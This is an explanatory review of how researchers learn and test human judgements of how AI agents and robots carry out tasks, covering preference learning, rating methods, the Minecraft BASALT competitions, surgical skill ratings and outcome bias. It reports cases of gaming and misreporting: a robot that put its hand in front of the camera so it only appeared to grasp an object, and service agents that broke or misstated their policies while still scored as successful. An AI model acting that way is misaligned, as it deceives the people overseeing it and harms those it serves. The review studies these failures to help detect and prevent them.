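# Learning human judgements of how a task is carried out

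## Outcome and conduct

The *outcome* of a task is whether the agent reached the stated goal, according to a rule, a test or a score. *Conduct* is how the agent carried the task out, including side effects, manner, risk and the quality of the work. When a robot carries a full cup of coffee across a room to a person, a simple rule can check whether the cup arrived, but not whether the robot did the job well. People watching will care whether it spilled coffee on the floor, whether it moved at a comfortable speed and how close it came to anyone on the way, and they may weigh these things differently. The distinction also applies beyond robots. For example, a project's maintainers may reject a program that passes every test because of how the code is written.

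Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to teach conduct to AI systems by collecting people's judgements of it and training a model to predict them. They use the model's predictions as a score when training or testing the systems.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, chooses the next action from what the agent has observed so far. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, which researchers often show to people as a video clip. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a number, the *reward*, as it acts, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the agent reached the goal. A *rater* is a person who judges an agent's behaviour for training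 or testing. A *reward model* learns to predict raters' judgements and then supplies the reward.

### Why an outcome reward leaves conduct open

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the cup arrives and 0 otherwise. The slow path around the sofa, the fast path that brushes someone's shoulder and the path that spills half the coffee all earn 1. Every policy that always delivers the cup has the same expected reward, the highest available, so nothing in training favours the policy people would prefer. Which one the robot learns depends on accidents, such as the network's starting values and which successes it found early.

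In practice something often breaks the tie, and it can favour the worse conduct. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cup that arrives after 40 steps is worth 0.67 and one that arrives after 50 steps is worth 0.61. If the extra ten steps are a detour around a person, training pushes the robot to skip the detour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the general problem with a robot that moves a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its way. A designer who rewards only moving the box implicitly expresses indifference to the rest of the room, and the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. The designer can subtract points for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything in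 it that a robot might damage.

Language models show the same effect. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for the required format. The model learned to reason well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Neither fault reduced its reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek then added readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language and, in a later stage, a reward based on human preferences.

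Robot attempts that are all labelled successes can vary in how they were carried out. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 2,300 real attempts at manipulation tasks by 15 kinds of robot. The robots succeeded in 58% of them, and 38.9% of those successes involved a harmful event (such as a collision or a spill), a repeated try at some step, or both. A language model did the first round of labelling, and people reviewed half of the annotations. Several of the source datasets were made to study failure, so the 38.9% figure is not an estimate for robots in general.

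The distinction also matters when testing a conduct score, because a score that mostly tracks success will agree with people as long as the test mixes successes with failures. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) measured how precisely simulated robots handled objects. Its score had a rank correlation with human judgement of 0.81 over all attempts and 0.61 among successful ones. Navasardyan and colleagues tested a learned reward model, Robometer-4B, whose correlation dropped from 0.73 to 0.22, although that comparison rests on three tasks with 10 to 15 attempts each.

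The reward should leave out conduct that is only a means to the goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advises that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". An agent that earns points for capturing chess pieces, for example, may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In the coffee example, however, conduct matters in itself, because people want the cup and also want not to be bumped into. The chapter's own example of a pick-and-place robot includes conduct in the reward, since the robot earns 1 for each object placed and loses a little at every step for jerky motion.

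### Where standards of conduct come from

Some standards are written rules. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of household robots, supplies house rules such as knocking and getting permission before entering a closed private room, or leaving the glass carafe alone. A robot that follows the carafe rule pours the water from a plastic jug instead. Written rules are the easiest standards to check, but agents that complete their tasks still break them. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three language models acting as airline and retail service agents under a written policy. Between 27% and 78% of the successes the benchmark counted involved a violation, such as breaking the policy, misstating it to the customer or ignoring the customer's stated wishes. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, judged the violations.

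The number of broken rules is a poor guide to how much anyone would mind. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score contained at least one procedural violation. One violation the paper highlights is sending the user text and calling a software tool in the same message, which the protocol forbade but few customers would notice or care about.

Other standards are shared expectations that the task does not state. *EgoNormia* (2025) uses the term "physical social norms" for those about bodily behaviour, such as the distance people expect others, including robots, to keep. In *NormAct* (2026), Zhao, Song and colleagues built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent could reach the same goal considerately or inconsiderately, for instance by using a crosswalk or ignoring it. Three recent models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in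 24.7%. Compliance rose when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and rose further when they stated the specific rule. In another test with one of the models, describing the relevant objects and people helped more than listing general norms from a database. This suggests that the model's errors came mainly from failing to recognise that a norm applied, rather than from lacking knowledge of the norm.

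These expectations are hard to turn into rules because people often cannot state them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes norms as implicit when members of a culture generally agree on the cases but cannot state a consistent rule behind them. Implicit norms can also contradict written ones. An earlier paper on the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), gives the example of a road where everyone is expected to drive at 75 miles per hour, regardless of the legal limit.

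Judgements of how a task is carried out may also depend on personal taste. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) had five users each teach a two-armed Baxter robot how to move groceries at a checkout. The users then rated the paths learned by their own robot and by other users' robots on a scale from 1 to 5. The two ratings differed by 0.6 on average, which the researchers took as a sign that preferences varied marginally. Personal taste may matter even less than this difference suggests, because two of the five users rated the other users' robots above their own.

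Whose judgement is worth collecting depends on where the standard comes from. If it is a written rule, a programmer can sometimes encode it without asking anyone. If it is an expectation shared within a culture, almost any rater from that culture may do. If it is a matter of personal taste, the judgement has to come from the person the robot serves.

### Why hand-written rewards for conduct tend to fail

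To write a reward for the coffee robot, a designer has to decide what to measure and how much weight to give each measurement. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses nearly the same task, with a robot arm carrying a fragile cup beside a person. Its candidate measurements include the tilt of the cup and the arm's distance from the person, from a laptop and from an apple. The apple probably doesn't matter, but even after the designer drops it, someone must still say how many centimetres of clearance are worth one degree of tilt, and people don't know such numbers offhand.

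Jain and colleagues compared hand-coded preferences with learned ones. An expert rated 1,300 robot paths, and the researchers measured how well each method's top three choices matched those ratings, with 1 as a perfect score. A planner with hand-coded preferences, such as keeping a flower vase upright, scored 0.57 on average, while the learned version scored 0.83. For tasks like moving a knife near a person, the hand-coded planner scored 0.31, barely above a planner that used only geometry (0.30), while the learned one scored 0.80.

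Their method did not need a perfect demonstration. The robot scored each path *y* in a situation *x* as *s*(*x*, *y*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*, *y*), where *φ* is a list of measurements such as tilt, jerkiness and distance to sharp or fragile objects, and *w* is a list of weights. The user either accepted the top path or supplied a slightly better one, *ȳ*, by picking it from a ranked list or by pushing the arm into place. The robot then added *φ*(*x*, *ȳ*) − *φ*(*x*, *y*) to its weights, which raised the weight of each measurement that was higher for the better path. Users needed about five corrections and five and a half minutes per task. The researchers chose the measurements by hand, so the method learned only how to weight them. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to a second robot, the PR2.

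The best-known case of a hand-written reward falling short is a backflip. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers describe spending two hours on a reward to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, flip backwards. The result, in their own variable names, was:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Roughly, the robot earns reward for rotating backwards, and earns more if it is high up, drives its joints in the direction they are already moving and travels backwards. Hopper did flip with this reward, but the researchers judged the flip "a lot less elegant" than one they had trained from human comparisons. They made this judgement themselves, from watching two animations. The difference may be because no term rewards landing upright or anything else that makes a flip look good.

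Language models can now draft reward code, which saves some of the labour. The backflip reward that a language model wrote in *Text2Reward* (2023) gives points for the speed of rotation at the foot joint in either direction and subtracts points for moving backwards, so it doesn't distinguish a backflip from a front flip.

### Learning behaviour from comparisons

The better flip came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. The system ran three processes at once. In the first, the agent acted and learned, with rewards only from the current reward model. In the second, the system picked pairs of one- to two-second segments of the agent's behaviour, and a person said which was better, called a tie or declined to compare them. The third refitted the reward model to these judgements, using a formula that converts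 the difference in two segments' predicted rewards into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other.

The researchers used this method to train three behaviours that had no ready-made reward:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper performs backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips consistently, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the behaviour |
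| A car keeps level with others in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300, with 4 million frames of play | Stays almost exactly level for a substantial part of the episode, but changes of background confuse it |

Enduro's own score rewards overtaking, so training on it would have eliminated the way the third agent learned to drive. The one-legged run is perhaps closest to the coffee problem, since moving forward is the goal and running on one leg is the manner. The evidence is limited because the researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and, with no score to check against, judged the results by watching videos.

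"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also covers tasks that did have a score, which was hidden from the agent. The raters were mostly hired contractors. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback clearly beat artificial feedback computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The official reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The researchers removed another official term, a penalty for large motor torques, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Raters can only teach the conduct they can see, and an agent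 can exploit this. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) later taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed at this, because a single frame does not show how many turns came before it. Much of conduct can likewise only be judged from a sequence, such as whether a robot hesitated or tried the same grasp four times. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) collected 1,032 preferences for a double backflip in 34 minutes, using an interface for comparing whole groups of clips.

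Preference learning has since moved to real robots doing household tasks. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a method with several reward dimensions averaged 75% success on four tasks, including folding shorts and plating toast. Methods that learned from a single overall preference averaged 33% and 34%. These results show that preferences can help a robot finish a task, but they don't measure how well it behaved along the way.

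### Reward modelling as a research programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward modeling as a general way to make agents act as their users intend. A reward model learns "what to achieve" from the user, and the agent learns "how to achieve it" through reinforcement learning. Conduct belongs on the "what" side of this division, though the wording can suggest otherwise. If a robot is carrying coffee, not spilling it is part of what the user wants, and the "how" is the motor commands that keep it from spilling.

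The programme rests on the assumptions that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption clearly holds for backflips, but some results, such as very technical work, are too hard for people to judge unaided. For these, Leike and colleagues suggest that agents trained on simpler tasks could help the user judge, though this approach also depends on judging being easier than producing.

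Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward always exists if acceptable behaviour is possible. Let *H* be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and suppose that every few steps the agent receives a reward only if its history so far is in *H*. An agent that maximises this reward will behave acceptably. The argument is correct but has little practical use, since it doesn't show that a model could learn *H* from a feasible number of judgements, or that an agent in training would find the right behaviour. They acknowledge this, and call the chance that agents will exploit errors in the learned reward "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

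They set aside the question of whose preferences should count and consider one agent serving one user. But a robot carrying coffee through an office has to satisfy both the person waiting for the cup and the people it brushes past on the way.

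## Collecting people's judgements of conduct

To weigh the wishes of the person waiting for the coffee against those of the people in the robot's path, a designer first needs to know what they think of its behaviour. Researchers ask people to compare clips, rate attempts, adjust a quality such as speed, or take the controls. They also study people's unprompted reactions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares six types of feedback, but it simulates them using an expert model, so it can't show how much effort each type requires from a person.

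### Comparing two clips

Raters can easily choose the better of two clips, as the researchers did to teach Hopper its backflip. They don't need to be able to do the task themselves, and because they see both clips, they don't need to keep a standard in mind. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider comparisons less prone than ratings to bias and inconsistency.

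A choice between two clips gives little information. If the preferred path was slower, smoother and further from the table, the rater might have cared about any of these differences, and a reward model can learn to reward the wrong one. The rater also can't say that both clips were bad. Some interfaces collect part of this missing information by letting people rank several clips, show how strongly they prefer one, or give a reason.

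Comparisons also need attempts that are roughly alike. It is hard to say whether a robot in an empty corridor did better than one in a crowded office. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method that avoids this problem. The rater watches one attempt and marks where it gets better or worse, or draws a curve of how well it is going. The marks show which moments mattered, but raters may mostly mark short actions that are easy to judge and miss problems that build up slowly.

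### Rating a single attempt

A rater can instead watch one clip and give it a grade, such as "good" or "bad". This shows whether the behaviour was acceptable, which a comparison can't. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried both methods with 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots. Each person graded clips of one to two seconds as good or bad and compared pairs of them, spending up to 30 minutes on each task. Participants averaged 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding and more discouraging.

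Kaufmann and colleagues write in their survey that comparisons are generally easier than ratings. The two findings may be compatible, because a choice between two grades is about the simplest rating possible. Each comparison also covers two clips, so people judged slightly more clips per minute when comparing.

On two tasks with a known score, agents trained from ratings did about as well as agents trained from comparisons, or better. Both methods also taught Hopper to do a backflip, and the researchers thought the flip learned from ratings was closer to what they wanted. They judged this themselves from videos, as with the original backflip.

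To learn from grades, the reward model adds up its predicted rewards over a clip and rescales the total to a number *R* between 0 and 1. It divides this range into one band per grade, and sets the boundaries so that each band holds as many clips as the rater gave that grade. This lets it fit both strict and lenient raters. If grade *i* has boundaries *b*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ₊₁, the predicted probability that the rater chooses it is proportional to

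exp[−*k*(*R* − *b*ᵢ)(*R* − *b*ᵢ₊₁)]

The exponent is positive inside the band, highest at its middle and negative outside it. The constant *k* reflects the rater's assumed consistency.

The method learns nothing from the difference between a good path and an excellent one if both get the same grade. The grades can also become very uneven over a long training run, which makes the reward harder to learn. Adding grades to the scale helps up to a point. When one of the researchers rated a simulated runner, scales with three to seven grades worked better than scales with two or eight.

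### Adjusting a named quality

People often know what they would change about an agent's behaviour, even if they couldn't write a reward for it. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. In the paper's method, the user watches an attempt and asks for more or less of a named quality, and the agent tries again until the user is satisfied.

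Someone, normally the agent's builder, must first rank about 200 clips for each quality. A model learns from these rankings to score how soft a movement is or how long the steps are. A second model learns a reward that rises as the agent's scores approach a chosen target. When the user asks for softer steps, the system moves the target, using a binary search over the possible values. Guan and colleagues also built a version that skips the scores and learns to make the smallest noticeable change in one quality while leaving the others unchanged. This version can take on new qualities more easily but succeeded less often.

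With the score-based version, the walking robot reached its target after an average of 3.75 adjustments, against 84.6 comparisons for ordinary preference learning. A car changing lanes needed about 4 adjustments, against 162 comparisons. These averages cover only successful trials and leave out the initial labelling, although that effort is spread over every later user. Both versions had trouble near the extremes, such as very soft movement.

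The test was artificial because the researchers drew 20 target behaviours at random for each setting and used a hand-coded measure to check whether the agent came close enough. It shows how quickly the system finds a known target, but not whether people with a vaguer wish would be satisfied with the result. *PECAN* (2024) provides some evidence from real users. After practising with both methods, people needed significantly fewer clicks to set a car's driving style directly than queries to set it through comparisons, although the styles they were aiming for were also chosen for the study.

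### Correcting and taking over

A person can also show the agent what it should have done. In a correction, they watch the whole attempt and then supply a better version, as users did with the Baxter robot at the checkout. In a takeover, they step in while the agent is acting, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car.

When a person corrects an agent's behaviour, researchers can compare the original and corrected versions to see what the person wanted changed. When a person takes over, researchers can't tell what the agent would have done next, such as whether a robot heading for someone's shoulder would have stopped by itself. They can treat the takeover as a negative judgement of the behaviour just before it, or train on what the person did afterwards. The timing of the takeover may also show how much risk the person would tolerate.

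Both methods take more skill than watching clips, and a takeover also takes constant attention. The person's own behaviour may also be a poor guide to their preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often don't demonstrate what they would want from a machine. Someone who brakes late may still prefer a car that brakes early.

### Reacting in ordinary use

People also react to agents without meaning to teach them. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of someone who grimaces at a household robot's cleaning, or cleans a surface again after the robot has finished. Such reactions take no extra effort, but they are hard to interpret, since the person may be cleaning again only because the surface got dirty again. In one approach described in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers first give people an incentive to want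 a known result, then learn from their faces how they react when the agent helps or hinders that result.

Written replies are easier to interpret, and coding assistants receive many of them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, which develops language models at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training a model on such replies. The replies came from senior software engineers at Alibaba who used a coding assistant in their daily work, for tasks such as fixing bugs and designing systems.

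The researchers divided each conversation into rounds, each with one message from the engineer and the assistant's full response. The engineer often judges that response in the next message. "No, revert it" is an explicit rejection, and rephrasing the same requirement is an implicit one. Accepting the result and adding a new requirement suggests approval.

A judge model, Qwen-Plus, extracted these verdicts. The researchers first removed the assistant's reasoning, long tool outputs and system prompts to keep the focus on the exchange. For each round, the model labelled the engineer's reaction as positive, neutral or negative, and recorded its confidence in that label and the reason for any negative reaction. It had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It separately recorded whether the reaction was fair, because people sometimes reject work that followed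 their instructions.

The resulting dataset contained 125,528 trajectories with 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers rarely praised good work and usually moved on to the next request, so the neutral labels probably include much of their approval. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones.

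The researchers tried three ways of training on this data. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to imitate all the assistant's responses equally. A reweighted version multiplied the training loss by 1.2 for text that drew a positive reaction, 1.0 for a neutral one and 0.8 for a negative one. Averaged over three coding benchmarks, the model solved 44.4% of tasks when the weight for negative reactions was 0.8, compared with 41.8% when it was 1.0. Lower weights gave worse results, 35.1% at 0.5 and 37.2% at 0, evidently because responses that annoyed the engineers still contained a lot of useful work.

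Reweighting can make the model imitate bad responses less, but it can't push the model away from them. The third method, Span-KTO, can. It treats each unbroken stretch of text with the same positive or negative label as a span *S*, and measures how much more probable the model in training, *π*, makes the span than the starting model, *π*₀, did:

*r*(*S*) = Σ [log *π*(token) − log *π*₀(token)]

The sum runs over the span's tokens (words or parts of words), each predicted from the text before it. The method compares *r*(*S*) with *z*, a running average over recent spans. With *σ* as the S-shaped logistic function, the loss is −*λ*₁*σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*)) for a positive span and −*λ*₂*σ*(−*β*(*r* − *z*)) for a negative one. Reducing the loss makes well-received spans more probable and badly received ones less probable. The constant *β* sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between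 *r* and *z*, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ weight the positive and negative spans. The model is fine-tuned on neutral text in the ordinary way.

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check repairs to real software, it solved 59.8% of tasks, against 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Reweighting gained only one percentage point there. On an internal benchmark, Span-KTO raised the success rate from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which measures whether an agent follows the instructions of the software it runs in, Span-KTO scored 67.4%, reweighting 67.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 62.3%. These figures compare the best saved version of each model.

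Most of these benchmarks measure outcomes, so the researchers also had a judge model score conduct on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in six categories, including inefficiency, poor communication and doing more than the user asked. On solved tasks, Span-KTO scored 0.5% to 6.8% higher than ordinary fine-tuning. On unsolved tasks, it scored 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication. This suggests that the model learned to make fewer pointless retries and explain the problem more clearly when it fails. But no engineer rated the new behaviour, and because Span-KTO solved more tasks, the two models' unsolved tasks may not be equally hard.

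The users were experts at one company who could give technical reasons for their complaints, whereas a beginner might accept badly written code without comment. Even these engineers complained mainly about results. Execution errors made up 56.6% of the reasons for negative reactions, and misunderstood requests made up another 21.1%.

### Separating conduct from outcome

The most direct way to focus raters on conduct is to show them only attempts with the same outcome. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) did this to compare robot movements derived from videos of people with movements that a person had controlled remotely. For each of 11 tasks, the researchers took 15 successful clips from each method. Ten participants, who didn't know which method had produced which clip, marked their preference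 on a scale from −100 to 100. They preferred the movements derived from videos in about 70% of pairs, or 80% with ties left out. Failures can't explain this preference, but it may not reflect conduct alone, because the instructions asked about the clips' value as training data as well as about safety and stability.

Using only successful attempts hides how an agent behaves when it can't finish a task. In the Qwen experiment, conduct differed most on unsolved tasks. Including pairs of failed attempts would help if both failed in a similar way.

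Researchers can also hide the result by ending the clip early. Raters who can't see whether the cup arrived have to judge how the robot is carrying it. Clips of one or two seconds often leave out the result anyway. But an early ending can also remove evidence about conduct, such as coffee that spills when the robot stops. If raters have to see the result, researchers can ask about outcome and conduct separately.

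Clip length also determines which kinds of conduct a rater can judge. A short clip makes it clear what the rater's answer refers to, but it can leave out repeated tries. A full attempt includes them, but a single grade for it doesn't show which moment the rater is praising or blaming. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one compromise, which is to ask about individual steps but group the questions by attempt so that the rater sees each step in context.

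A reference attempt gives raters a fixed standard. Without one, people may compare each clip with the ones they have just seen, and a clumsy robot can look good after ten worse ones. White and colleagues showed their participants examples of desired and undesired behaviour before they began. The choice of example matters, because raters may treat slowness as part of the standard if the only good example is slow.

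Asking people to explain their judgements in writing can make them more careful. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which collects human judgements of simulated robots, found that written explanations led to more accurate answers.

### Human verdicts as the final test

Researchers also use people's judgements to test finished agents. An early large-scale example was BASALT, a pair of competitions in the video game Minecraft in 2021 and 2022. Teams built agents for four tasks that came with a description in English but no reward: finding a cave, making and photographing a beautiful waterfall, penning farm animals next to a village house, and building a new house in the style of a village. The agents also had to avoid harming the villages.

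*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the one that had done it better. The TrueSkill rating system turned thousands of these judgements into a ranking. It estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after each comparison. Estimates for new agents change quickly because they are still very uncertain. The organisers rescaled the scores for each task and averaged them over the four tasks.

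This method lets people judge qualities that nobody can program, but its scores are meaningful only within the group of agents compared. The scores are also noisy when agents are closely matched. Shah and colleagues thought that repeating the evaluation might have put the top three teams in a different order. The organisers also separately compared how humanlike the agents' behaviour was, and the overall winner, team KAIROS, came first in that comparison too.

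In 2022 the organisers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to justify each choice. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports that the justifications helped a lot in filtering out careless answers. The organisers removed 417 answers and kept 3,049. The share of draws fell from 80% in 2021 to between 27% and 44%, depending on the task, though the change of raters may partly explain this. Two expert human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, far above the best agent, GoUp, which scored 0.73.

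The competitions provide more evidence about testing conduct than about learning it. GoUp relied largely on hand-written scripts and on image detectors trained to recognise things such as caves and animals. In 2022, KAIROS learned a reward from human comparisons and scored −0.36, slightly below the organisers' baseline, which only imitated human players. In 2021, another team trained a reward model on automatic labels that ranked human clips above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy but didn't visibly improve the agent, perhaps because the labels contained too little information about how to do the task.

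*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset of 2022 verdicts that the organisers published. Raters chose the better player in each pair and answered several other questions about the two, which gave 27,905 comparison points in all. For the waterfall task, they said whether each player had made a waterfall and ended the video looking at it. They also said who had moved more efficiently, chosen the better location, taken the better picture and seemed more human. For the village house task, they said whether each player had harmed the village, for example by damaging farms or taking animals from their pens, and whose house better matched the local style.

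Asking separate questions revealed differences that a success rate would have missed. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but it did much worse on location, picture quality and the other measures. Conduct can't be the whole score either. The researchers expected an agent that acts at random to do badly on everything except avoiding harm, since an agent that builds nothing has little chance to damage a village. The answers took about five minutes each and cost $14,849 in total, or nearly $5 for each pair kept.

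*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tested a newer agent in the worlds from the 2022 competition but replaced the human verdicts with fixed rules. An agent passes the waterfall task if it places the water and ends with the waterfall in view. These rules are cheaper to apply and make the results easier to reproduce, but they don't measure whether the waterfall is beautiful or well placed.

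Robotics researchers still use pairwise judgements. *RoboArena* (2025) compares policies on real robots at several institutions, without fixing the scenes or tasks in advance, and combines the results into one ranking. The evaluators don't know which policy is which. *RobotArena ∞* instead shows people two simulated attempts with the same starting conditions and instructions. *R2S-Eval* (2026) also ranks policies by preferences between videos, but it gets those preferences from a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. Its rankings therefore reflect human judgement only as far as the model's outputs match the choices people would make.

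## How far people agree, and what distorts their judgement

A model that matches people's choices is only as useful as those choices. If raters prefer one robot's movements purely as a matter of taste, the model can learn what looks pleasant but not what is careful or safe. Researchers can check whether ratings reflect more than taste in surgery, where surgeons can rate each other's technique from video and hospitals record how the patients fare afterwards.

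### Whether ratings of conduct predict harm

Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, collected one representative video of a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity, from each of 20 surgeons in Michigan. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated the technique in each video from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared the ratings with the complication rates in the records of 10,343 patients, adjusted for differences in the patients' risk.

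| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Second operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The raters watched one operation per surgeon, yet their ratings were related to how thousands of other patients fared, which is hard to explain if the ratings reflected only taste. But each quarter of the ranking contains just five surgeons, and technique may not be the whole cause. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports that the top-rated surgeons performed 240 obesity operations a year and the lowest-rated 105, so the top-rated surgeons' teams may also have been better at caring for patients afterwards.

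The ratings predicted less beyond that operation and its early complications. In the same follow-up, surgeons rated high and low on gastric bypass had almost the same complication rate in another obesity operation, sleeve gastrectomy (5.7% and 5.5%). *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* found no difference by surgeon rating in weight loss a year after gastric bypass. Ratings have predicted harm in some other operations. The review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* lists a study of 171 colon operations in which complications followed 8.7% of those whose videos passed an assessment and 25% of those whose videos failed. A conduct score therefore needs checking against the particular harm it is supposed to prevent, in the task where people will use it.

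### Models that predict surgeons' ratings

Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so several groups have trained models to produce them. Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, used recordings of eight surgeons stitching practice material with a surgical robot. A heart surgeon had scored each attempt from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as respect for tissue. The best model used video. When tested on surgeons who were not in its training data, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the heart surgeon's. A similar model given only the instruments' motion reached 0.61.

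Another of the video models reached 0.90 when its training data included other attempts by the same surgeons, but only 0.57 on new surgeons, so it may have learned to recognise individuals. The same doubt applies to the best video model in *SurgSkill-Bench* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which had an average error of 0.15 points on a five-point scale when tested on 214 one-minute clips of simulated surgery. The records of who performed each clip were incomplete, so the researchers couldn't ensure that no surgeon appeared in both the training and test clips.

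General-purpose models do worse on unfamiliar material. In *X-AQA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained one model to judge sport, exercise, rehabilitation and practical skills. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.61 on new examples from familiar datasets and 0.24 on unfamiliar datasets of rehabilitation exercises and surgical tasks. Three commercial models scored between 0.19 and 0.32 on the unfamiliar datasets. In diving, which has detailed scoring rules, specialised models reach 0.96.

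Few researchers have tried such systems on real operations. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* counted 37 studies of skill assessment and training. About five used real operations, and only three validated their system externally or at several centres. Hu, Dang, Ding and their colleagues measured only agreement with raters, so their results don't show whether the models' scores would predict complications as the Michigan surgeons' ratings did.

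### Outcome bias

The Michigan raters judged technique without knowing how the patients fared. Knowing the result of a decision changes how people judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students read two versions of the case, well separated, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. Across seven such pairs, they rated the same decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well.

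The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. In a later experiment, other students judged simple gambles with known odds, so the result could not show whether the choice was good. They also gave higher ratings after a win.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. After a failure, people were harsher on a physician who had decided for the patient (0.45) than on a patient who had decided for himself (0.90). This may matter for AI agents, which also act on someone else's behalf. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan,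 2024) reports the same effect in experienced pilots, so experience offers limited protection.

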